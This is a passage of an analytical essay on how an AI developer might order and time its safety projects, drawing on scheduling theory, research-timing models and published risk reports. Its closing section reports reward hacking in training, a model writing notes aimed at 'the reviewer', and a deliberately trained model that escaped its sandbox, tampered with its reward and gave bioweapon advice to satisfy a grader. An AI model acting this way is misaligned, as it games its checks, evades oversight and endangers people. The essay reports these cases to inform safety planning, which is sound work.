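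**Some projects depend on others.** Suppose the misalignment study D needs the repaired model from A. D has the highest score but can't go first, so the developer can treat A and D as one project that takes 5 months and is worth 7. This project scores 1.4 under Smith's rule, which puts it between B and C, so the order is B, A, D, C. The formula with an average deadline of 24 months gives the same order, and the dependence lowers the expected value only from 19.3 to 19.0.

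Lenstra and Shmoys show that this kind of bundling works for chains of projects and for many branching patterns, while the general problem is NP-hard. Neither formula covers a project that changes the deadline, as publishing the study might.

**Some projects are useful before they are finished.** Half of a programme of safety tests, for example, may find half of the faults. If every project's value builds up evenly during the work, Smith's order is best whatever the deadline. This follows from a result that Lenstra and Shmoys give for costs that build up over time. Earlier months are more likely to fall before the deadline, so the team should start with the work that adds the most value per month.

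If the team knew the deadline was month 24, it would finish D and B and then complete 15 of C's 24 months, for a total of 5 + 9 + 20 = 34, which is more than the 32 it would get from C alone. A developer that can split a long project into separately useful pieces doesn't have to finish the whole project to benefit from it.

In the collection edited by Lenstra and Shmoys, Michael Pinedo proves that when jobs have uncertain, "memoryless" durations, ranking them by value divided by average duration maximises the expected value finished by any common deadline, even a known one. A job's duration is memoryless if the average time remaining is the same however long the team has already worked on it. Pinedo comments that "the fuzzier the data", the more likely a simple rule is to be best on average, which agrees with the findings on tallying and equal division.

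But a two-year engineering project is rarely memoryless, since after 23 months the team is usually nearly done. A search for a research breakthrough is closer to memoryless.

**Projects with their own starting costs.** Agnetis and colleagues add a cost that the company must pay for each project it selects, whether or not the project succeeds. The company then has to choose which projects to do as well as their order. In the example, including C at the end of the queue adds 7.4 to the expected value, so if hiring the specialists now would cost the equivalent of 8, the company should drop C.

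When jobs have different costs, this problem is also NP-hard. The obvious shortcut is to keep adding whichever job helps most. This works if all jobs have the same cost or the same chance of success, but otherwise it can fail even with three jobs. In one example, the shortcut yields 0.103 and the best selection yields 0.113.

The most important difference for a real developer is that it has several teams. If two equally able teams face an average deadline of 24 months, one can start C immediately while the other does D, B and A. The expected value is 23.6, and nobody has to wait two years for the short projects.

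Finding the best division is NP-hard even for two teams, but *The Largest-Z-ratio-First algorithm is 0.8531-approximate for scheduling unreliable jobs* (Agnetis and Lidbetter, 2019) analyses a simpler method. The company ranks the projects by the same score as before and gives the next one to the team that will be free first, which corresponds to the paper's machine with the best chance of still running. This always achieves at least 85.3% of the best possible expected value. In the example, one team gets D, A and then C, and the other gets B, which is worth 22.6, or 96% of the best. If the company uses Smith's scores instead, the same method keeps the total loss from delay to at most about 21% above the lowest possible.

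The simple rule still starts C five months later than it should. A company with many teams can correct for this by checking, before it follows the ranking, whether it can give its longest project its own team from the first day. That assumes the teams are interchangeable, but few companies have two teams that could both do C.

### Research that may fail

Some projects fail however much time the team has. If the team learns this only at the end, the only change the formulas need is to multiply the project's value by its chance of success. If the team can find out earlier, it can stop and spend the remaining months on something else, so the order of the steps within the project also matters.

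In the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends that when all parts of a project must succeed, people start with the part that gives the most information per unit of time about whether the project will work. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, as many people do, but a fundamental obstacle in the hard part often made the earlier work useless. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, since a part can be hard because it is slow rather than because it is likely to fail.

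One of his examples has an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one that takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the easy task comes first and fails, the researcher saves the 240 minutes that the hard one would have taken. The expected saving is 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. Starting with the hard task saves an expected 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy one should go first. But if the hard task took only 2 hours, or the easy one had a 95% chance of success, the hard one should go first, because either change would cut the expected saving from starting with the easy one to 12 minutes.

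These calculations assume that a task fails only at its end. Steinhardt's second method assumes that failure can come at any moment, at a constant rate. A task with success probability *p* and duration *T* then has a failure rate of −ln(*p*)/*T*, and the task with the highest rate goes first. The easy task has a rate of about 0.0035 per minute and the hard one about 0.0038, so this method narrowly reverses the order. It favors hard tasks more than the first method does because it assumes that a task that is very likely to fail will usually fail early. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice, and when the methods disagree by this little, the choice hardly matters.

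He prefers the second method for longer projects because, he says, the first requires comparing every possible order. But the first method also reduces to a score. Lenstra and Shmoys give it for an inspector who tests the parts of a machine until one fails. The inspector ranks the tests by the chance of failure divided by the cost. If we replace cost with time, the score is (1 − *p*)/*T*, and it works for any number of independent parts. Under both methods, a team starts with the hard part if its chance of failure is high relative to the time it takes.

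Suppose project B needs a four-month tool for recording what AI researchers do and a two-month trial of whether human reviewers can catch errors planted in that research. The tool has a 95% chance of working and the trial has a 50% chance. Dividing the chance of failure by the number of months gives the trial a score of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the tool a score of 0.05/4 ≈ 0.01, so it is better to run the trial first.

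Steinhardt thinks teams can do better still by "de-risking", which means checking with little effort whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. Before preparing a huge dataset, for instance, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and look at them. His evidence is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though he had made other changes too.

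A short early test can also move a project up the company's list. Suppose C depends on whether researchers can work on an isolated network at all, and a six-month prototype will show whether they can. The prototype has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the team needs another 18 months to finish C, which is then worth 64. If it doesn't, the team stops, so C's average value is still 32.

C's expected value if the team starts it now is still 11.8, but the chance that the deadline arrives during the work falls from 63% to 43%, because half the time the work ends after six months. C's score therefore rises from 18.6 to 11.8/0.43 ≈ 27.6, which moves it ahead of the repair (A) and makes the order D, B, C, A. The total rises only from 19.3 to 19.4 because A is the only project after C. A developer with a long queue would gain more.

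### Starting with the monkey or the pedestal

Steinhardt's parts each end in a clear success or failure. Much research goes on without a result, and the team has to decide when to give up. Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) study this case in a preliminary paper, *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*. The title comes from a story Astro Teller of Google X tells about a project to have a monkey recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. Teller advises starting with the monkey. People are tempted to build the pedestal first because it shows progress, but that work is wasted if nobody can train the monkey.

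If a team can try each component only once, the best order follows the inspector's rule: start with the component that has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost. This doesn't always put training the monkey first. Suppose the training costs 10 and works 20% of the time, while the pedestal costs 1 and works 90% of the time. The scores are 0.8/10 = 0.08 for the training and 0.1/1 = 0.1 for the pedestal, so the team should build the pedestal first. If the pedestal were certain to work, its score would be zero and the team could build it last.

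In the paper's main model, each component is either possible or impossible. If it is possible, success comes at a constant rate while the team works on it. Each month of work without success therefore makes it less likely that the component is possible. For example, if a component has a 50% chance of being possible and, if possible, would take three months of work on average, six months of work without success lower that chance to about 12%.

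Smirnov and colleagues prove that in this model the team should keep working on the component it chose until it succeeds or the whole project is no longer worth pursuing, and never switch components after a period of failure. Failure makes the current component look less promising, but since every component is necessary, the whole project looks less promising too, and switching makes no sense. If the model fits its project, a safety team that gets stuck on the hard part and turns to the easy parts in the meantime is making this mistake.

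For "moonshots", where success is worth far more than the effort it takes, the team should start with the component that would take the least time *if it is possible*. If two components would take equally long, the team should start with the one more likely to be impossible.

When the prize is huge, the order depends mainly on how quickly each test gives an answer, and the chance of failure matters much less than in the one-shot case. The team gives up only after a very long search, so most of the expected effort goes into searching for something impossible. A component that is more likely to be impossible is more informative to test, but testing it also takes more effort on average, and the two effects nearly cancel.

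Safety research that might prevent a catastrophe looks like a moonshot in this sense. But the model has no deadline, and a deadline could force a team to give up long before a patient company would. The best order for a developer with little time may therefore be closer to the one-shot rule, which does favour starting with a part that is likely to fail.

The advice never to go back also depends on what the team is unsure about. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) considers a researcher who needs only one approach to work and can spend resources to come up with new ones. When an approach hasn't worked yet, the researcher can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

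A researcher who knows how hard the problem is should not return to an abandoned approach. If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, because repeated failure with the new ones suggests that the problem is hard and that the researcher may have dropped the earlier ideas too soon. Wu also finds that, as the search goes on, the researcher should spend longer on existing approaches before trying each new one.

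Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a developer may need only one method that works, so its search for a method resembles Wu's problem. A team should therefore keep records of the alignment methods it drops, including how long it tried each one, since it may have reason to come back to them. Building the chosen method into a product is closer to the monkey and the pedestal, because every part has to work.

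## Should preparation for an early arrival of dangerous AI come first?

A month of safety work can achieve more at one time than at another, and work that would help if dangerous AI arrived in 2028 may be useless if it arrives in 2040. The scheduling formulas leave this out because they assume that a project has a fixed value as long as the team finishes it in time. A developer therefore has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. An early arrival may be less likely than a late one, but it leaves much less time to prepare.

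Most writers on this question had donors and individual researchers in mind, so a company has to adapt some of their arguments before using them.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Toby Ord described the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His argument for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that the danger came from something else or that ordinary AI researchers would have fixed the problem anyway. Ord thought that early research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

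Four other effects make early work more valuable:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction improves all the work that follows.
- **Self-improvement.** Training, better organisation and political influence last for years, so people who acquire them sooner can use them for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent on recruiting early might bring in a hundred hours of work later, although growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined.
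- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research also has many steps that people must do in sequence. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

In one survey at the time, the median date experts gave for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more research on specific risks afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real or would attract other researchers to it.

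That decade is over, and a frontier developer can see much more than Ord could, because it can study its current model and often an unfinished version of the next one. Nearsightedness is therefore a weak reason to delay work on a system that is months away, though it is still a good reason not to design detailed protections for systems several generations off.

Ord's effects also help distinguish the four projects in the running example. The misalignment study (D) is partly course setting, because its findings could redirect other work. Methods for checking AI safety research (B) are a kind of self-improvement. Protecting model weights (C) probably has the most serial depth. Repairing the current model (A) is direct work with none of these advantages.

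### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that uncertainty about the deadline is another reason to start specific research early. Only people working now can do anything about a risk that comes soon, whereas many people will have a chance to work on one that comes late.

Counting from 2015, he compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Each unit's value is the probability of its scenario multiplied by the chance that the unit solves the problem.

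Cotton-Barratt estimated that chance by assuming logarithmic returns, which he thought reasonable when nobody knows a problem's difficulty to within several orders of magnitude. Every doubling of the total work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore *k*/*r*, where *k* is a constant and *r* is the total work that people will do before they need the solution.

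Some of today's work will turn out to be irrelevant, so he also included a factor *n* for how relevant present work is. With *S* for the soon scenario, *L* for the later one and *p* for probability, the value of early-arrival work divided by the value of late-arrival work is

*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

The last ratio has the late scenario in the numerator because an extra unit of work is worth less when many others are working on the same problem.

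Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios, as well as the ratio his other model uses for the work people had already done. He got eight estimates of the probability ratio and five of each of the others.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
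| Total work, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past work, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, an extra unit of work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as one on late arrival, even though the researchers thought late arrival more than four times as likely.

This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work on a problem attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it will still be 1% higher in thirty years. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total is, so it no longer matters how long people have to prepare. It only matters how hard it is to raise the total by 1%, which depends on how much work people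 have already done. The ratio becomes

*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S),

where *h* is past work. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

The models give different results mainly because of the factor of 10 for total work. Without growth, work on early arrival is valuable because few people will have time to add to it. With growth, work on late arrival has more time to attract other people, which cancels that advantage and leaves only the factor of 3 for past work. Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose two extremes and expected the truth to lie between them. A company preparing for the next two years is closer to the model without growth, because two years is too short for much compounding.

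The estimates varied so much that the medians deserve little trust. For the model without growth, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and leaned slightly towards doing more to prepare for early arrival.

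He also warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns strongly affected the result. If the chance of success instead rises with the square root of the total work, an extra unit of work on a problem that gets ten times as much work as another is worth about a third as much (1/√10), rather than a tenth. The ratio then falls from 3.3 to 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.16 ≈ 1.04, which makes the two kinds of work almost equally valuable.

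In 2015, "soon" meant before 2035, and the median forecasts of many well-informed people now fall before that date. Researchers who prepared for AI by 2035 were betting on a scenario that most of their colleagues thought unlikely, and the bet looks much better today. Cotton-Barratt had worried that few people would take it, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event usually ends up looking foolish.

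### How fast to spend

Donors can also save their money and spend it later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money a community of donors has set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

Spending has diminishing returns. By the paper's estimates, doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much influence. Research slowly becomes outdated. Influence loses value faster, halving in about three years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The funder's wealth grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

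In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each possible arrival year, the model multiplies the probability of arrival by the chance of success, with a 2% annual discount for other disasters. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total across all years.

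Cook and Corlouer reported these approximate rates for the rest of the 2020s, as a share of the funder's capital per year:

| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year. For problems of medium difficulty, the best plan achieved about 39% more than spending a constant 4% a year if the median arrival date was 2030, but only 12% more if it was 2050.

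The difficulty of safety has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows. If safety is harder, the funder should spend faster when the median is early but save when it is late. Saving is better in the late case because the funder starts on the flat left end of the S-curve and needs a lot of money to reach the steep part.

The S-curve also limits the case for preparing for early arrival. With logarithmic returns, the least-prepared scenario always gains the most from extra work, but on the S-curve that Cook and Corlouer used, the gain from a little more preparedness is proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*), where *Q* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *Q* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. If a developer thought it had a 1% chance of surviving an early arrival and a 50% chance of surviving a late one, a little more preparedness would be worth about 25 times as much in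 the late case. This argument justifies neglecting early arrival only for a developer who thinks that case is nearly hopeless.

The recommended rates depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. When he replaced most of the single guesses with ranges, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. A two-stage plan did best at about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's greatest weakness was that it left out research by everyone else.

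Saving also proved riskier than the model assumed. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt within three weeks of their report.

The same model gives a rough value for better forecasts. Suppose a funder is nearly certain that AGI has a median arrival date of about 2039, then becomes nearly certain that it is 2027. Switching to the best plan for the new date raises the model's measure of success by about 40%. If the funder's belief instead shifts from 2027 to 2039, switching plans raises it by about 20%. But a funder whose confidence in the early date rises only from 40% to 60% gains very little by switching.

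*Enough about AI timelines* goes further and argues that a project that depends on every small change in forecasts is probably too fragile to work on. In the running example, the same order was best for every average deadline between about 5.5 and 40 months. A developer should therefore reconsider its plan after news as large as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but needn't do so after every new forecast.

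### The debate in 2026

People who favour preparing for an early arrival usually say that few others are doing so and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AI comes soon. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned whether these reasons are sufficient. They compared how much good someone could do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date was.

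Later dates give people more time to gather resources and understand the problem, though other people will also do more of the work. MacAskill and Taylor added a consideration that they thought others had neglected. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well, and how well it goes may depend on the date. They give the formula in a newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*:

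gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

*P* is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and *K* is how good the future would be in that case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The subscript 0 means without the extra effort, and 1 means with it. The first term is the gain from making a takeover less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the future if no takeover happens.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *K* by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society doesn't later go wrong in working out or combining its values. Taylor's estimate was 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27 for 2035, about 30% higher. MacAskill's estimates were much lower, but his 2035 figure was about 50% higher than his 2027 one. Both thought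 2045 was worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

By these figures, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point before a 2035 arrival would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points before a 2027 arrival. MacAskill and Taylor found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately would achieve the larger reduction before 2027. They doubted that funders would, because a new project can't train staff and use billions of dollars within a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively recommended preparing for dates around 2045.

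MacAskill and Taylor wrote that 2027 might have come out best if they had made their estimates on another day or used a slightly different model. Even if they are right, a factor of 1.5 is small compared with the factor of 10 for total work in Cotton-Barratt's model, and would matter most to someone who already thought the two scenarios were nearly equal.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, also separates probability from influence but reaches a conclusion more favourable to early work. He considers when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may not be when AI reaches a given level of capability. He quotes rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt: 15% of the importance lies before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Then he gives work before 2029 three times the weight, because few people are doing it and today's companies and methods will probably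 still matter. Work after 2036 gets a third of the normal weight. After rescaling to 100%, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

In his example, someone is choosing between policy work now and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the extra weights, starting now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With them, starting now scores 87 and the degree about 60. He took the weights from a survey about a slightly different question and warned that they could be "totally wrong", but starting now scores higher as long as work before 2029 deserves more than 1.2 times the normal weight, well below the factor of three.

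A developer faces the same choice when it decides whether its best researchers should spend the next year on safety work or on training new staff.

### Hedging and betting

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought recommends hedging, which means doing somewhat more to prepare for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments hedge too little, but he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on an early date.

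Ord's main argument against such a bet is that slow projects lose less value than people think. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to an effect on the world. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have if time were no concern. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

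The reduction is larger for people who expect AI sooner. If AI has a 70% chance of arriving within five years, a five-year project keeps only 30% of its value, so it has to be more than three times as good as an immediate alternative. A project could still meet that standard. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord says that a project could easily lose half its value to the risk of being late and still be worthwhile if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the effect.

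Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. A five-year project isn't a bad choice beforehand just because people can imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived shortly before they finished it. Minimax regret has a similar weakness when good probabilities are available.

Ord explains hedging with the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The town couldn't build lava defences in time for an early eruption, so it needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the defences, because otherwise it would waste ten years if the eruption came late.

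The town can do both jobs because different people can do them. Ord wants the same for AI, with somebody preparing for each plausible arrival date. Individuals can specialise in whichever period suits them, as long as they don't all choose the same one.

Some people argue that most long-term work should wait. If dangerous AI arrives soon, only work done now will help, and if it doesn't, people can still switch to long-term plans. Forethought notes that researchers who prepare for 2027 also build skills and organisations that remain useful if AI comes later. But it also warns that delaying long-term work often has a drawback. If a project must take five years, starting it three years late means finishing it three years late, however many people join at the end.

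### What changes for a company at the frontier?

MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced researchers to prepare for dangerous AI arriving early. A developer's safety staff closely resemble those researchers, since they already know the models and can start right away.

The advice for funders applies less well to a company. A donor who spends nothing this year has more money next year, but a company can't save a researcher's month or a week on its chips. It has to use them now, whether for safety work, building up its capacity or something else. Cook and Corlouer also built a version of their model in which urgent work uses up skills, staff and trust. With a median AGI arrival in 2030, they recommended using 5–10% of this capacity a year. However, they wrote in 2022 and assumed almost no chance of AGI within the first few years. They noted that a larger chance would call for more urgent work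 immediately, and many forecasters now think AGI has a larger chance of arriving that soon.

A developer can also get more warning than a donor. In the main model, a "fire alarm" that lets funders spend 10% of their money in the last six months raises the measure of success by 36%. The company training a dangerous model would probably be the first to hear such an alarm, but it needs a plan for those months and staff who can carry it out. *What's the short timeline plan* (partly available in an online repost) raises the concern that developers had published few such detailed plans for dangerous AI arriving by 2027.

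A company that is among the leaders today has another reason to prepare for early arrival. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading companies will very likely achieve it. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them. Protections that fit only one company's models would then not cover the leading developer's models, even if the company finished them on time. A published study such as D would still be useful to whoever was ahead.

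Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough estimate of how strong the overall case is. In this example, "early" means before 2029, "late" means any time after that, and a developer is assumed to do five times as much relevant work before a late arrival as before an early one. The factor of five is invented, but the relevance ratio of 1.5 is the Oxford researchers' median, and the probabilities are roughly those of Erdil (20%) and Kokotajlo (at least 50%). With a 20% chance of early arrival, the probability ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and with logarithmic returns the formula gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 5 ≈ 1.9.

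| Chance of arrival before 2029 | Value ratio, logarithmic returns | Value ratio, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.4 |

A ratio above 1 means that the next unit of work should go to preparing for early arrival. At Kokotajlo's probability, the ratio is above 1 under both assumptions about how quickly returns diminish. At Erdil's, the answer depends on which assumption is right, and nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish for safety research. If returns are logarithmic, preparing for early arrival should come first whenever the probability of early arrival is above about 12%.

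The ratio applies only to the next unit of work, and it falls as a company does more to prepare for early arrival. With a 20% chance of early arrival and logarithmic returns, the next unit of either kind of work is equally valuable when total work for late arrival is about 2.7 times total work for early arrival. So even a company that should do more for early arrival now shouldn't put all its effort there.

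The factor of five could also be far too high. Developers expect AI systems to do much of the safety research shortly before the deadline, whether it comes early or late. Suppose staff do 2 units of work before an early deadline and 10 before a late one, and AI adds 20 units in both cases. The totals are 22 and 30, and the factor falls from 5 to about 1.4. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the value ratio with logarithmic returns is only about 0.5, which favours preparing for late arrival.

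But a company can't count on those 20 units. Introducing an interview with Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin pointed out that companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security at the critical time, but none has committed to a particular share. Competition might make even a sincere promise hard to keep. A company that doubts it will follow through has a stronger reason to prepare for early arrival now.

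Finally, the models rest on the assumption that safety work can't change the arrival date. Cook and Corlouer thought this was nearly true for donors, at least if AGI was close. It is much less true for a company that decides when to train one of the world's most capable AI systems. If the company can delay an early arrival by six months, every safety project has six more months to finish.

On these arguments, most of a developer's safety staff should prepare for an early arrival first, except where a long project is one that only the company can do. Universities and governments can train future researchers or start new fields while the company concentrates on the next two years, but nobody else can protect its model weights. A developer with enough security engineers should therefore give C its own team now, as in the earlier two-team example, while other teams work on B and D.

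## How much effort should go to present models rather than future ones?

A developer preparing for dangerous AI to arrive early still has faults to fix in the models it has in use today. The people who could fix them are often the ones who could prepare for the next generation. Under Clymer's second rule, they would spend most of their time preparing, because the extreme risks from present models are probably small compared with those from future models.

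### The case for preparation

The argument for preparing for later models depends on how much one more month of work would reduce the risk from present models and from later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that present models have a 0.1% chance of causing an extreme catastrophe and later models have a 10% chance. If a month of work removes a hundredth of either risk, work on present models removes 0.001 percentage points, while preparing for later models removes 0.1 points, a hundred times as much.

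This advantage is too large, because it assumes that preparation works as intended and that mitigation does nothing for later models. Write *P* for the present risk and *L* for the later one. Let *q* be the share of its intended effect that preparation really has on later models. It is below 100% because the developer may prepare for the wrong danger, as Ord warned, and because a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Let *c* be the share of mitigation's effect that carries over to later models. The relative values of a month of work are then

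preparation: *q* × *L*

mitigation: *P* + *c* × *L*.

Preparation is worth more if *q* − *c* > *P*/*L*. In the example, *P*/*L* is 0.01, so *q* only has to exceed *c* by more than one percentage point. When the present risk is this small, the choice depends mostly on whether work designed for future models will help with them more than repairs to present models will.

If *q* is 50% and *c* is 10%, preparation scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and mitigation scores 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so these scores don't justify putting all the effort into preparation. With logarithmic returns, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the best split is proportional to the scores, so mitigation gets 1.1/6.1, or 18%. In the table, *L* stays at 10% and *q* at 50%, while the other two numbers vary.

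| Present risk (*P*) | Carry-over from mitigation (*c*) | Best share for mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 38% |
| 1% | 10% | 29% |
| 4% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% |

The comparison favours mitigation once the present risk exceeds 4%, two-fifths of the later risk. Raising the carry-over from 10% to 30% has the same effect as raising the present risk from 0.1% to 2.1%, so a developer could easily divide its effort badly if it debates only the present risk.

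Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, holds both beliefs that the argument depends on. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

### Why is the present risk low?

Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk from its models has risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating for misalignment was "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's assessment.

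The assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives several reasons for the rating. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, which they credited mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also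 led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its November review, which reached a similar verdict on automated research. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, since METR found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research.

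The reason for the low rating matters more to a developer's priorities than the rating itself. If safeguards were keeping the risk down, the company would have tested measures to build on. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage yet, that protection will disappear as they improve, and the company needs a replacement before then. The October review strengthens the case for preparation on this point.

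The reviewers' doubts about detection, however, favor more effort on present models, because they make *P* uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the present risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is then 0.59%, which raises the best share of effort for mitigation from 18% to 24%. The extra effort should probably go to monitoring first, since better monitoring would help show which figure is right.

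Limited capability explains less of the low risk from misuse, because safeguards on present models already prevent some of that risk. In a public reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that trials of how much the company's models help people with biology had given concerning results, and that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. These safeguards also need upkeep. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material.

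The argument for preparation is about how to spend the next month of work, and it assumes existing protections stay in place. If a developer moved the people who maintain its biological safeguards to preparation, it would raise *P*, the number it had used to justify the move.

### What developers learn from present faults

A developer can learn things from fixing present models that it doesn't learn from planning for future ones. The best-documented example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. Sometimes the model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

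Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company noticed this habit in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training. It then built tools to watch for such behaviour and extended them with each generation of models. In February 2026, people using the tools saw a newer model, Mythos Preview, writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the environments. By spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

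Researchers at the company then tested the possible effects of these faults by deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, which was meant to isolate it from other systems. It also attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

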